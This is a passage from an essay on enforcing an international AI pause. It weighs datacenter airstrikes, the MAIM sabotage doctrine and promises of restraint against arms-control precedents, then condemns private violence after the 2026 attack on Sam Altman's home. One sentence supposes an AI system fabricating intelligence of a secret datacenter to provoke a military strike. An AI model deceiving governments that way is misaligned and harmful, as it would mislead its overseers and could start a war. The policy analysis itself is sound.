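Yudkowsky would have the allies strike even at the risk of nuclear retaliation, but he doubts that North Korea would retaliate, because it probably knows that retaliating would end badly for it. He may be right, but North Korea's rulers could reason the same way about the allies. They might keep the datacenter, expecting the allies to hold back because they know how badly a strike on a nuclear power could end.

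Accidents also raise the risk of war. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported several incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A conventional missile aimed at a North Korean datacenter might look on radar like one aimed at the country's leaders or its nuclear weapons, and a commander would have only minutes to tell which it was. The allies could announce the target in advance, but this would give the country time to move the chips or strengthen its air defences.

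A government that expects an attack may also strike first, for instance at the airbases the bombers would use. It might let junior officers launch nuclear weapons if they lose contact with the capital, which would make the threat of retaliation more believable but an accident more likely. The critics also warn that an AI system with the goal of weakening humanity could fabricate evidence of a secret datacenter to frighten governments into attacking. This would be easier if governments were readier to strike on intelligence reports.

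### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence that could begin without a signed agreement. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The United States and China would each expect the other to sabotage any project that seemed likely to produce a dominant or uncontrollable AI. If sabotage and then missiles failed to stop the project, the country trying to stop it might attack targets unconnected with AI.

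Hendrycks and his colleagues think great powers would behave this way anyway, and that governments can make the behaviour safer by discussing it in advance. Under MAIM, the saboteur tries to stop the project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage is feasible because frontier datacenters are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

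*Superintelligence Strategy* mainly aims to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this sets the limit dangerously late. If the process took days or weeks, a rival might not notice it in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. But AI also takes over research gradually, so a company could keep advancing without ever taking a step that clearly justified an attack. Foreign spies would also have to judge abilities that developers often fail to predict. *Superintelligence Strategy* answers that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because the state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

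MIRI also doubts that sabotage would achieve enough. Developers watch a training run closely and can restart it from a saved copy. Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In exercises, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the work but did not stop it. A delay is a small loss to a government that expects to win 10,000. To deter it, a rival might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would make a wider war more likely.

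Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a government which halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. In the numerical example, that would reduce the loss from a strike to zero, and building would be worthwhile however small the chance of success. A real attack would also waste the money spent on the project and might kill people, so the loss would not be zero, but it could be far below 400. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would still be useful even if it didn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its datacenters, and its refusal to negotiate would show its intentions. That would slow the rival, but the other side would then face a well-protected enemy it had decided not to trust.

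*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. MAIM therefore works best if both countries leave their datacenters somewhat vulnerable. Delaney lists what a supporter of MAIM might recommend, including building datacenters far from cities and not giving them the very highest level of cybersecurity. Companies would find the second hard to accept, since the same weaknesses would help criminals steal their models.

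Wildeford also argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that, unlike in nuclear deterrence, a country may not know who sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja think this hardly matters, because a country that expects its AI project to be sabotaged has less reason to start it, whoever the saboteur is. It matters more for preventing war, because a government may retaliate against the wrong country.

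Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would fear losing its power, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these give about a 25% chance that MAIM would slow AI by six months or more. The estimates are one person's guesses, but they show how many doubtful steps the argument needs. MIRI asked in 2025 why there was not already visible sabotage to stop AI, apart from export controls. One possible answer is that neither the American nor the Chinese government was yet convinced enough of AI's rewards or dangers to act.

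A treaty can draw the line much earlier, at the number of chips in a building, which inspectors can count. MIRI recommends drawing the line earlier for deterrence without a treaty too, but it sponsors the draft treaty and so has an interest in how the two approaches compare. The draft treaty tells members how to stay safe and how to answer suspicions before anyone attacks, whereas under MAIM each government has to guess how much progress its rival will tolerate. But MAIM can start while governments still distrust each other too much to sign a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the fear of sabotage to push governments towards inspections and eventually an enforceable agreement.

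### A promise of restraint

Hendrycks and Khoja think an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Patell and Guest, who work at two AI policy institutes, ask how the United States could make such a promise more believable. They want to reduce the chance that a rival starts a preventive war because it expects American AI to threaten its survival. They ask the United States to show that it would not use powerful AI to destroy another country's independence, but they don't ask it to stop building such AI.

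In their model, a promise of restraint is believable only if an aggressive government would lose at least as much as it gained by breaking it. Suppose such a government values domination at 10,000 and would lose 400 from a ruined reputation. It would make the same promise as a peaceful government and break it later. So the enormous prize that makes a violator hard to deter also makes it hard to believe the leader of the race when it promises restraint.

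Spending money to show good faith doesn't solve this. An aggressive government has even more reason than a peaceful one to pay for a few quiet years, because it expects to dominate everyone afterwards. Leaders also change, and a president who sincerely promised restraint might leave the technology to a successor who hadn't.

Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures. American companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could tighten its control over covert action and surprise attacks. A more speculative proposal is to place many American AI chips in a country the United States does not control. Americans would use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Patell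 and Guest concede that Washington is very unlikely to accept anything like this today. Rivals would also struggle to confirm that it had no secret models lacking the promised limits.

The promise may not need to be perfect, though. Suppose Beijing sees a 50% chance that AI could provide a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it against China. The combined danger is 12.5%. If American restraint halved the last chance, the danger would fall to about 6%, which might be low enough to keep China from starting a war. These numbers are also invented, but Patell and Guest similarly argue that restraint becomes much more feasible when rivals are unsure what the United States can and will do.

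In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr of RAND, an American policy institute, prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, emphasise resilience too. A country that could withstand an AI-assisted attack would have less to fear from coming second, and its rivals would gain less from coming first. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, however, because MAIM needs AI projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage.

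Restraint and resilience address the fear that somebody will use superintelligence to rule the world, but they do little about Yudkowsky's fear that nobody could control it. If he is right, China gains nothing from a promise about how Washington would use a superintelligence, and would want Washington not to build one. Under a mutual halt, neither government would have to trust the other with a superintelligence, but every other country would still have to trust both not to abuse their power to enforce the halt.

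## What past arms control and preventive strikes show

No government has bombed a datacenter to stop an AI project. The closest evidence comes from attempts to control nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the gases that damaged the ozone layer. In some of these cases, nobody checked whether countries kept their word. In others, governments threatened to stop trading with violators or to bomb them, and occasionally carried out those threats.

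### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or even 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their weapons and forbids its other members from acquiring any. Those members get help with civilian nuclear power, and IAEA inspectors check that they don't use it to make bombs. The agency can report violators to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions, but the treaty contains no threat of force against them.

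Comparing the 25 nuclear powers Kennedy warned of with today's nine exaggerates what the treaty achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and had reason to choose a frightening number. Not every country that could have built a bomb did so, but many never wanted one, and historians also credit American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, Soviet control over Eastern Europe, and restrictions on nuclear exports.

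North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 and tested its first bomb in October 2006, almost 21 years later. Critics of an AI treaty conclude that the nuclear treaty stopped only countries that weren't very motivated to build a bomb. Defenders of an AI treaty reply that 21 years is a long time to delay a motivated government. In the early 1990s, inspectors noticed irregularities at North Korea's nuclear plants, and the United States considered bombing them. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, quotes William Perry, then the defence secretary, as saying that the Americans "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". In 1994 North Korea instead agreed to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. Inspections had helped expose the cheating, but stopping the reactor took a bargain made while war seemed possible. The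 freeze lasted about eight years, until the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. A 21-year delay for AI would cover about 70% of the thirty years that Yudkowsky thinks researchers may need.

Cheating may also encourage more cheating. Between 1968 and 2010, countries inside the nonproliferation system were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons when there had been more violations in the years just before.

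India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not violate it by building bombs. India made its first one with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian use. Fuhrmann reports that Egypt planned to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1967, and that the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant, which India called off at the last minute. After India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, the United States imposed sanctions on both, but it lifted most of them in 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. A coalition enforcing an AI pause might likewise lift penalties on a country whose help it needed.

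### Threats that leave few traces

Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that the apparent failure of most sanctions on nuclear programmes is misleading. He compared countries from 1950 to 2000, listed American sanctions episodes, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. He finds that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by writing it into law, the threat has deterred countries from starting programmes, but sanctions have not stopped programmes already under way. Nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*.

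Miller explains this as a selection effect. Countries that depend on American trade and protection have the most to lose, so they never start nuclear weapons programs. The countries that do are isolated regimes that care least about sanctions, and they are the only cases where sanctions are visibly tried.

Suppose 20 governments want a nuclear bomb. The threat of sanctions deters 15 of them, five go ahead, and sanctions then stop one of the five. An observer would count one success in five attempts, although the policy had stopped 16 of the 20 governments. But if the 15 had never wanted a bomb, the observer would see the same thing, and the policy would have stopped only one. Similarly, if nobody violated an AI treaty for many years, it would be unclear whether the threat of airstrikes had deterred anyone or whether nobody had been planning to build what it banned.

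Historians can sometimes tell the difference by finding out what leaders wanted. South Korea and Taiwan both faced dangerous enemies and had begun work on a bomb before the American threat became credible. In 1976, under American pressure, South Korea gave up its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. Taiwan tried again in secret until 1988, when a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA defected. The United States then made Taiwan shut down its reactor. These cases are more convincing than the statistics, because countries that depend on the United States usually also have its protection, which may make them want a bomb less. Julia MacDonald, who reviewed Miller's later book for ISSF, an academic forum on security studies, nevertheless found his emphasis on sanctions convincing.

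If Miller is right, the threat of losing access to AI chips would work best on countries that have no frontier project yet and buy from American suppliers. It would work much less well on China, which has a frontier project and plans to make its own chips. Miller (2019) also recommends giving countries that strike a bargain prompt and meaningful relief from sanctions, which echoes Schelling's point that a threat needs a promise.

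### Promises that nobody could enforce

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had renounced its germ weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation.

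In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Western governments grasped the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Historians have suggested that Soviet officials cheated partly because they assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, the Americans had no good way to convince them otherwise.

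This case is probably the strongest precedent for the fear that an AI treaty would restrain only honest countries. But the convention had none of the inspections, registers or export controls in the MIRI draft. The case also supports the draft's reliance on whistleblowers, but it doesn't support the hope of catching cheats in time, because Pasechnik defected 14 years after the convention took effect.

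Critics of an AI treaty also cite the Budapest Memorandum of 1994. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to attack it. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

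Nobody promised in the Budapest Memorandum to fight for Ukraine, although people often describe it as a guarantee. The only help the United States, Britain and Russia promised was to seek Security Council action if someone attacked Ukraine, or threatened to, with nuclear weapons, and Russia could veto that action. The United States and Britain later sent Ukraine large amounts of weapons, which the memorandum did not require. The agreement succeeded in leaving Ukraine without nuclear weapons but failed badly to protect it. If a great power asks a government to hand over its AI chips in return for a promise, that government is likely to remember this failure.

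### Did bombing Osirak stop an Iraqi bomb?

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted inspections of the reactor. Israel had secretly sabotaged the project and had issued no public ultimatum, so the raid provides evidence about the effects of bombing but little about the effects of threats.

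American officials later credited the raid with preventing Saddam Hussein from getting nuclear weapons before the 1991 Gulf War. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, thinks they were wrong. He begins with how much plutonium the reactor could have made. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kg, and the time needed to produce that much varies widely across the estimates he collected.

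| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |

Israel, which carried out the raid, had the highest of these estimates. That doesn't mean it was dishonest, since the most frightened government has the most reason to assume the worst. But the first member to strike under the MIRI draft might also be the one with the most alarming estimate.

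Reiter also doubts that Iraq could have diverted the plutonium unnoticed. French technicians worked at the reactor every day, and making enough for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods. If anyone had noticed, France could have stopped supplying fuel.

After the raid, Saddam released his leading nuclear physicist from prison and told him to build a bomb in secret. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. He considers Jeremy Tamsett's defence of the raid the best. Tamsett argues that the raid forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved so difficult that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991.

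Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on newer Iraqi sources, finds that the raid set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also pushed Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route. A decade later, Iraq was still close to being able to make a bomb. Reiter, by contrast, writes that Saddam had already ordered work on a bomb in 1979. He relies on a memoir by the Iraqi scientist Khidhir Hamza, whose reliability several people, including former weapons inspectors, have questioned, so Braut-Hegghammer's account is probably more reliable on this point.

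Iraq's programme ended because Saddam invaded Kuwait, lost the war and had to admit inspectors who took it apart. Defenders of the raid can say that a ten-year delay was therefore enough, but Israel could not have planned on those events in 1981. The inspectors also had trouble proving that nothing was left, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq no longer had.

### Which programmes get bombed

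*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) covers the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a government attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Including the plans that governments dropped reduces selection bias, though plans that stayed secret are still missing. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that governments were more likely to consider an attack if they had fought the other country before, if that country was a harsh dictatorship, or if the two had very different foreign policies. The likelihood of retaliation or international condemnation made no clear difference.

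Earlier fighting had the clearest effect. The journal version of the study (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) estimated it at 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In 2020, another team reran the original code on the original data and got the same numbers. This rules out a calculation error but doesn't test whether the pattern holds outside these few cases.

Leaders often say they decided against attacking because they feared the consequences. Fuhrmann's later survey reports that American officials decided against bombing Chinese nuclear sites in the 1960s and North Korean ones in 1994 partly because they feared a larger war. President George W. Bush refused to bomb a Syrian reactor in 2007 because he expected "severe blowback". These accounts may fit the statistics because the study counts serious plans as well as attacks, and a government that fears its enemy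 may plan an attack and then drop the plan to avoid a war.

Several democracies built or considered building a nuclear bomb, but every country without nuclear weapons whose nuclear facilities were attacked was undemocratic. A coalition enforcing an AI pause might be similarly selective. Even if its treaty threatened France and North Korea in identical words, North Korea would have much more reason to believe the threat.

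Fuhrmann and Kreps examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime raids caused modest delays. Wartime raids were less effective, because bombers missed or nobody knew where the important sites were. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps point out that Israel's two peacetime targets were easy ones: Osirak, and the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007 after President Bush refused to. Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their programme in one place and relied on foreign suppliers. Syria did not retaliate, and it bulldozed the ruins. These successes are weak evidence about harder targets, because governments tend not to attack those.

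They also found that raids delayed a programme most when the target was still far from having a bomb, which is also when the legal case for force is weakest. Braut-Hegghammer reaches a similar view in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*. A country that has barely started may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, whereas one that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to want a deterrent. For AI, this suggests that a strike would work best on a country with one building full of smuggled chips, and worst on a country with its own chip factories and thousands of researchers.

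### Syria's chemical weapons

In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. The American government estimated more than 1,400 deaths. Syria had accepted an old ban on using gas in war, but it had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans possessing chemical weapons. President Obama had called their use a red line a year earlier, and he now prepared airstrikes against Bashar al-Assad's government.

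The threat looked weak, since the British Parliament had voted against taking part and Obama had asked for approval from a Congress that seemed likely to refuse. Yet within weeks Assad accepted a plan, negotiated by Russia and the United States, to join the convention and give up his stockpile. By June 2014, in the middle of a civil war, ships had carried away the roughly 1,300 tonnes that Syria had declared. Most accounts credit the American threat together with pressure from Russia, Assad's protector. Assad also had a good reason to accept, since he avoided the airstrikes and stayed in power.

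Assad did not give up all his chemical weapons. His forces dropped chlorine on rebel areas from 2014, and in April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase it said the attack had come from. A year later, after another chemical attack, the United States, Britain and France bombed three more sites. When Assad fell in December 2024, international inspectors suspected that Syria might have more than 100 undeclared chemical weapons sites.

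This is the clearest case of a threatened airstrike leading to disarmament without being carried out, at least at first. Even partial disarmament was worthwhile, because 1,300 tonnes of poison could no longer kill anyone. It would be worth less with AI if Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence. A country that surrendered most of its AI chips would make slower progress, but if it eventually built superintelligence with the rest, surrendering the others would not have saved anyone.

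### Iran since 2025

Iran was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty when Israel began bombing its nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. The IAEA's board had declared Iran in breach of its obligations the day before, but nothing in the treaty authorised an attack. The United States joined on 22 June with bombs designed to reach underground plants, and a ceasefire took effect two days later. Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran*, a Romanian report based on Reuters, says the campaign destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants at the centre of Iran's programme.

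In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought such an attack was unlikely, partly because Iran and Israel had never fought each other directly. That had changed by 2025, as the two countries had exchanged missile strikes twice in 2024, so although the forecast failed, the reasoning behind it held up fairly well. Fuhrmann and Kreps also doubted that an attack would work, because Iran had spread its programme over many sites, might have secret ones, and had the engineers to rebuild.

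The bombs did more damage than those doubts suggested, but inspectors lost track of what was left. In June 2026 the IAEA said it had no information on Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium and was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities", according to Ynetnews' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks* reported that by November the agency still had not visited any of the seven sites attacked in June 2025 and could not account for more than 400 kg of enriched uranium.

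The agency had planned to inspect several places, including a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. That visit was due on 13 June, the day the bombing started. Mediafax reports that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material. Iran's mission in Vienna says inspections can't resume until someone deals with the security consequences of the attacks. The Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, has said Iran needs to study leaving the treaty.

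The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. They said they wanted to prevent an Iranian bomb, though they also gave other reasons. A ceasefire in April broke down in July. The New Arab puts the death toll of this second war at 8,000 or more, compared with 11 at Osirak.

Nobody has reported an Iranian bomb, so the strikes may have delayed one, as their supporters hoped. It is too early to say by how long, and it may be hard to tell even later because inspectors are shut out. Similarly, if a coalition enforcing an AI pause bombed one datacenter in a member state, the host might expel inspectors from all the others, and the coalition would then know less about the surviving chips than before the attack.

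### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited, and later banned, CFCs and similar gases. It threatened to restrict trade with countries that didn't join. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members and later stop selling to them, and they restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Every country eventually joined. Members have phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals covered, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

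The economist Scott Barrett gives the trade rules much of the credit, because a country that stayed out would have lost customers and gained little. Others emphasise that DuPont and its competitors developed substitutes, and that rich countries paid poorer ones to switch. Members rarely had to cut off trade with any country. That could mean the threat worked very well or that it was barely needed, so this case has the same selection problem as nuclear sanctions.

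Some producers cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Air measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. China's government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The government had little reason to protect these producers, which helped. It might be less willing to expose a secret AI project of its own.

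The MIRI draft's similar rule for AI chips should be more powerful, because fewer countries can make these chips than could make CFCs. But the rule is weakened because the countries with the most important AI projects also control much of the chip supply.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear warheads earn nothing, so most governments gave up little income by renouncing them, but a halt to frontier AI would hurt some of the world's most valuable companies. CFCs were profitable too, but their makers could sell substitutes. Hospitals might accept existing models and specialised AI in place of new frontier models, but investors who have already paid for the next generation are unlikely to.

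Nuclear power is a closer commercial parallel to AI than the bomb is. Fuhrmann reports that countries that received help with civilian nuclear programmes were, on average, more likely to pursue weapons later. Under the MIRI draft, members would keep large datacenters for permitted uses, along with the staff who know how to run them. A government that left the treaty or expelled the inspectors could use both to train AI models.

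Detecting a secret AI project might be about as hard as detecting a nuclear one, or much harder, depending on its size. Enrichment plants are usually large and employ hundreds of people, yet American planners missed some Iraqi sites in 1991, and Iran kept a plant near Qom secret until 2009. A frontier datacenter would be at least as conspicuous as an enrichment plant. A warehouse with 1,000 chips would be harder to spot, much like a Soviet germ laboratory that looked from outside like ordinary civilian research. There is also no AI equivalent of the air samples that revealed the CFC-11.

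The comparison is less favourable because AI projects can move faster than nuclear programmes. Diplomats had years to bargain with North Korea, and Iraq still had no bomb ten years after the strike on Osirak. The hidden warehouse could finish a banned training run in 12 days, although a run that size would be far from producing a superintelligence. The effect of a strike would also fade faster than it does against a nuclear programme. Suppose bombs destroy 10,000 AI chips and the country takes two years to recover. If the computing power needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, the country can then repeat its project with about 1,100 chips, which are cheaper to buy and easier to hide.

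The great powers also had an easier role in nuclear arms control than they would in an AI pause. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their own weapons while they stopped others from getting any. An AI treaty would bind the countries that are ahead. Other governments might consider that fairer, but the United States and China would have to give up something they already have.

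There are even fewer precedents for bombing a nuclear power's facilities. The United States considered striking Soviet nuclear facilities in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union considered striking China's in 1969, but neither did. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's reactor during the Gulf War and missed. None of these cases shows that an airstrike on North Korea today would end well.

Finally, the older agreements were meant to prevent harms that people had already seen. Governments negotiated over nuclear weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima, and poison gas had killed soldiers in the First World War long before the Chemical Weapons Convention. Nothing comparable has happened with AI, and many experts doubt that it will.

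Governments don't always wait for proof. They signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. But scientists had already measured the hole, and they can't measure a superintelligence before one exists. A smaller AI disaster might persuade governments to act if it came early enough and they agreed on its cause. So far, the attack on Hugging Face has led to pauses at the company responsible, but not to a ban.

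## What studies of protest say about unlawful violence

People who want an AI treaty want governments to enforce it, but critics also raise the possibility of violence by private citizens. One charge is that anyone who really believed AI would kill everyone would favour attacking AI companies now, so the believers must be either insincere or dangerous. Another is that warning of extinction and writing about airstrikes encourages attacks, even if the writers don't intend it. Both charges became more pressing in April 2026, when police arrested a young man who feared extinction and accused him of trying to kill the head of OpenAI.

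### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set a gate on fire. Less than an hour later, a man tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away and threatened to burn it down. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, there. Nobody was hurt. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors and admitted an attempt to kill Altman.

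He faces eight state charges, including two of attempted murder, which together carry between 19 years and life in prison. Federal prosecutors also charged him with destroying property with explosives, which carries five to twenty years, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that in federal law includes incendiary devices. They said they would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, and the law presumes him innocent.

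The two sides disagree about his state of mind. His lawyers say he had been seeing a psychiatrist since February and was in acute psychosis at the time. Courthouse News reported in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* that the district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said there was no evidence of mental illness and that he "understood what he believed his mission to be". The judge who refused him bail in May accepted that he might be seriously ill but thought he was a danger to the public. In June, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf. Nobody has shown that she knew of any plan. On 8 July, a judge set his preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's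 SF home* (2026).

Moreno-Gama had some contact with two activist groups. He joined PauseAI's public forum about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there. PauseAI said that he had no role in the group and that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, though it had flagged one as "ambiguous". *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he also joined the forum of Stop AI, a smaller group that protests at AI companies' offices, and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. Both groups condemned the attack, as did the Future of Life Institute, whose president said that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI" (Newsmax, *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home*, 2026).

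In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that Sam Kirchner, a cofounder of Stop AI, was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. Kirchner had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another leader of the group during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He was still missing in April. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025 and remains committed to nonviolence. Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI's American branch, had earlier expelled both of Stop AI's founders from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law in their protests.

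Both sides can cite these events. The groups had clear rules against violence and enforced them, but both men were still drawn to the cause, and someone excluded from a group can still be dangerous.

Fear of extinction is also only one source of anger about AI. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a new datacenter. Gibson said he found a note reading "No data centers" under his doormat, but police named no suspect or motive. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* reported that Princeton researchers had counted at least six cases of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or datacenters in a year. People who live near datacenters complain mostly about noise and electricity bills, so some of this hostility would continue even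 if nobody talked about superintelligence.

### Would a sincere believer turn to violence?

The charge of insincerity is worth taking seriously. Most people accept that private violence can be right in extreme circumstances, and many Germans now honour the officers who tried to kill Hitler in 1944. Someone who expects AI companies to kill eight billion people seems to face even higher stakes. Yudkowsky also accepts that a state may bomb a datacenter with people inside, so critics ask how he can condemn a citizen who acts on the same belief.

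Yudkowsky's main answer in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* is that private violence would not save anyone. He compares it to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which wouldn't work whether the parent was 10% or 99.9% sure of the diagnosis. He thinks researchers are as replaceable as companies. If the one about to make the next discovery died in an accident, somebody else would make it a few months later. He asks his critics whether, if they read that he had been arrested for attacking an AI company, they would conclude that superintelligence would never happen.

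He also points out that people in 1945 who feared nuclear war worked for international controls. They did not attack the owners of uranium mines to prove their sincerity, because that would not have stopped other countries from wanting the bomb.

The same answer applies to the comparison with the German officers who tried to kill Hitler in 1944. They had good reason to think that Hitler's death could change the course of the war, and they lived under a dictatorship that had abolished every lawful way to remove him. No AI executive has that much power over the industry, and people who oppose it can vote, sue, protest and lobby.

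An argument that violence is useless might not persuade someone who thinks he has found an exception, so a moral argument is also needed. A private attacker acts on his own judgment of a prediction that most specialists consider unlikely to come true, and the people he might kill have no chance to answer him. If his certainty justified violence, so would the certainty of anyone equally convinced of some other catastrophe. Zvi Mowshowitz's rule that political violence would be wrong even if it worked is meant to rule out this kind of reasoning.

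Violence could also make a treaty less likely by turning voters and politicians against the people who want one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty which would remove the danger has a 10% chance of success, and that an attack lowers this to 9%. That loss is equivalent to 72 million expected deaths for someone who puts the chance of extinction at 90%, and 4 million for someone who puts it at 5%. If an attack really does turn people away, then the more likely someone thinks extinction is, the more reason he has to avoid such an attack.

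### Campaigns, experiments and an election

Yudkowsky says that "statistics" show nonviolent movements are more successful, but he does not name a study. The best-known figures come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Each campaign had at least 1,000 participants and sought to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or secede. Chenoweth and Stephan classified each one as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved all its aims within about a year of its peak and had clearly helped to bring that about.

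By this measure, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference mainly to the number of people who took part. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 members and the average violent one about 50,000. Older people, parents and the cautious can join a strike or a march more easily than a guerrilla band, and soldiers are less willing to shoot at a crowd that may include their relatives.

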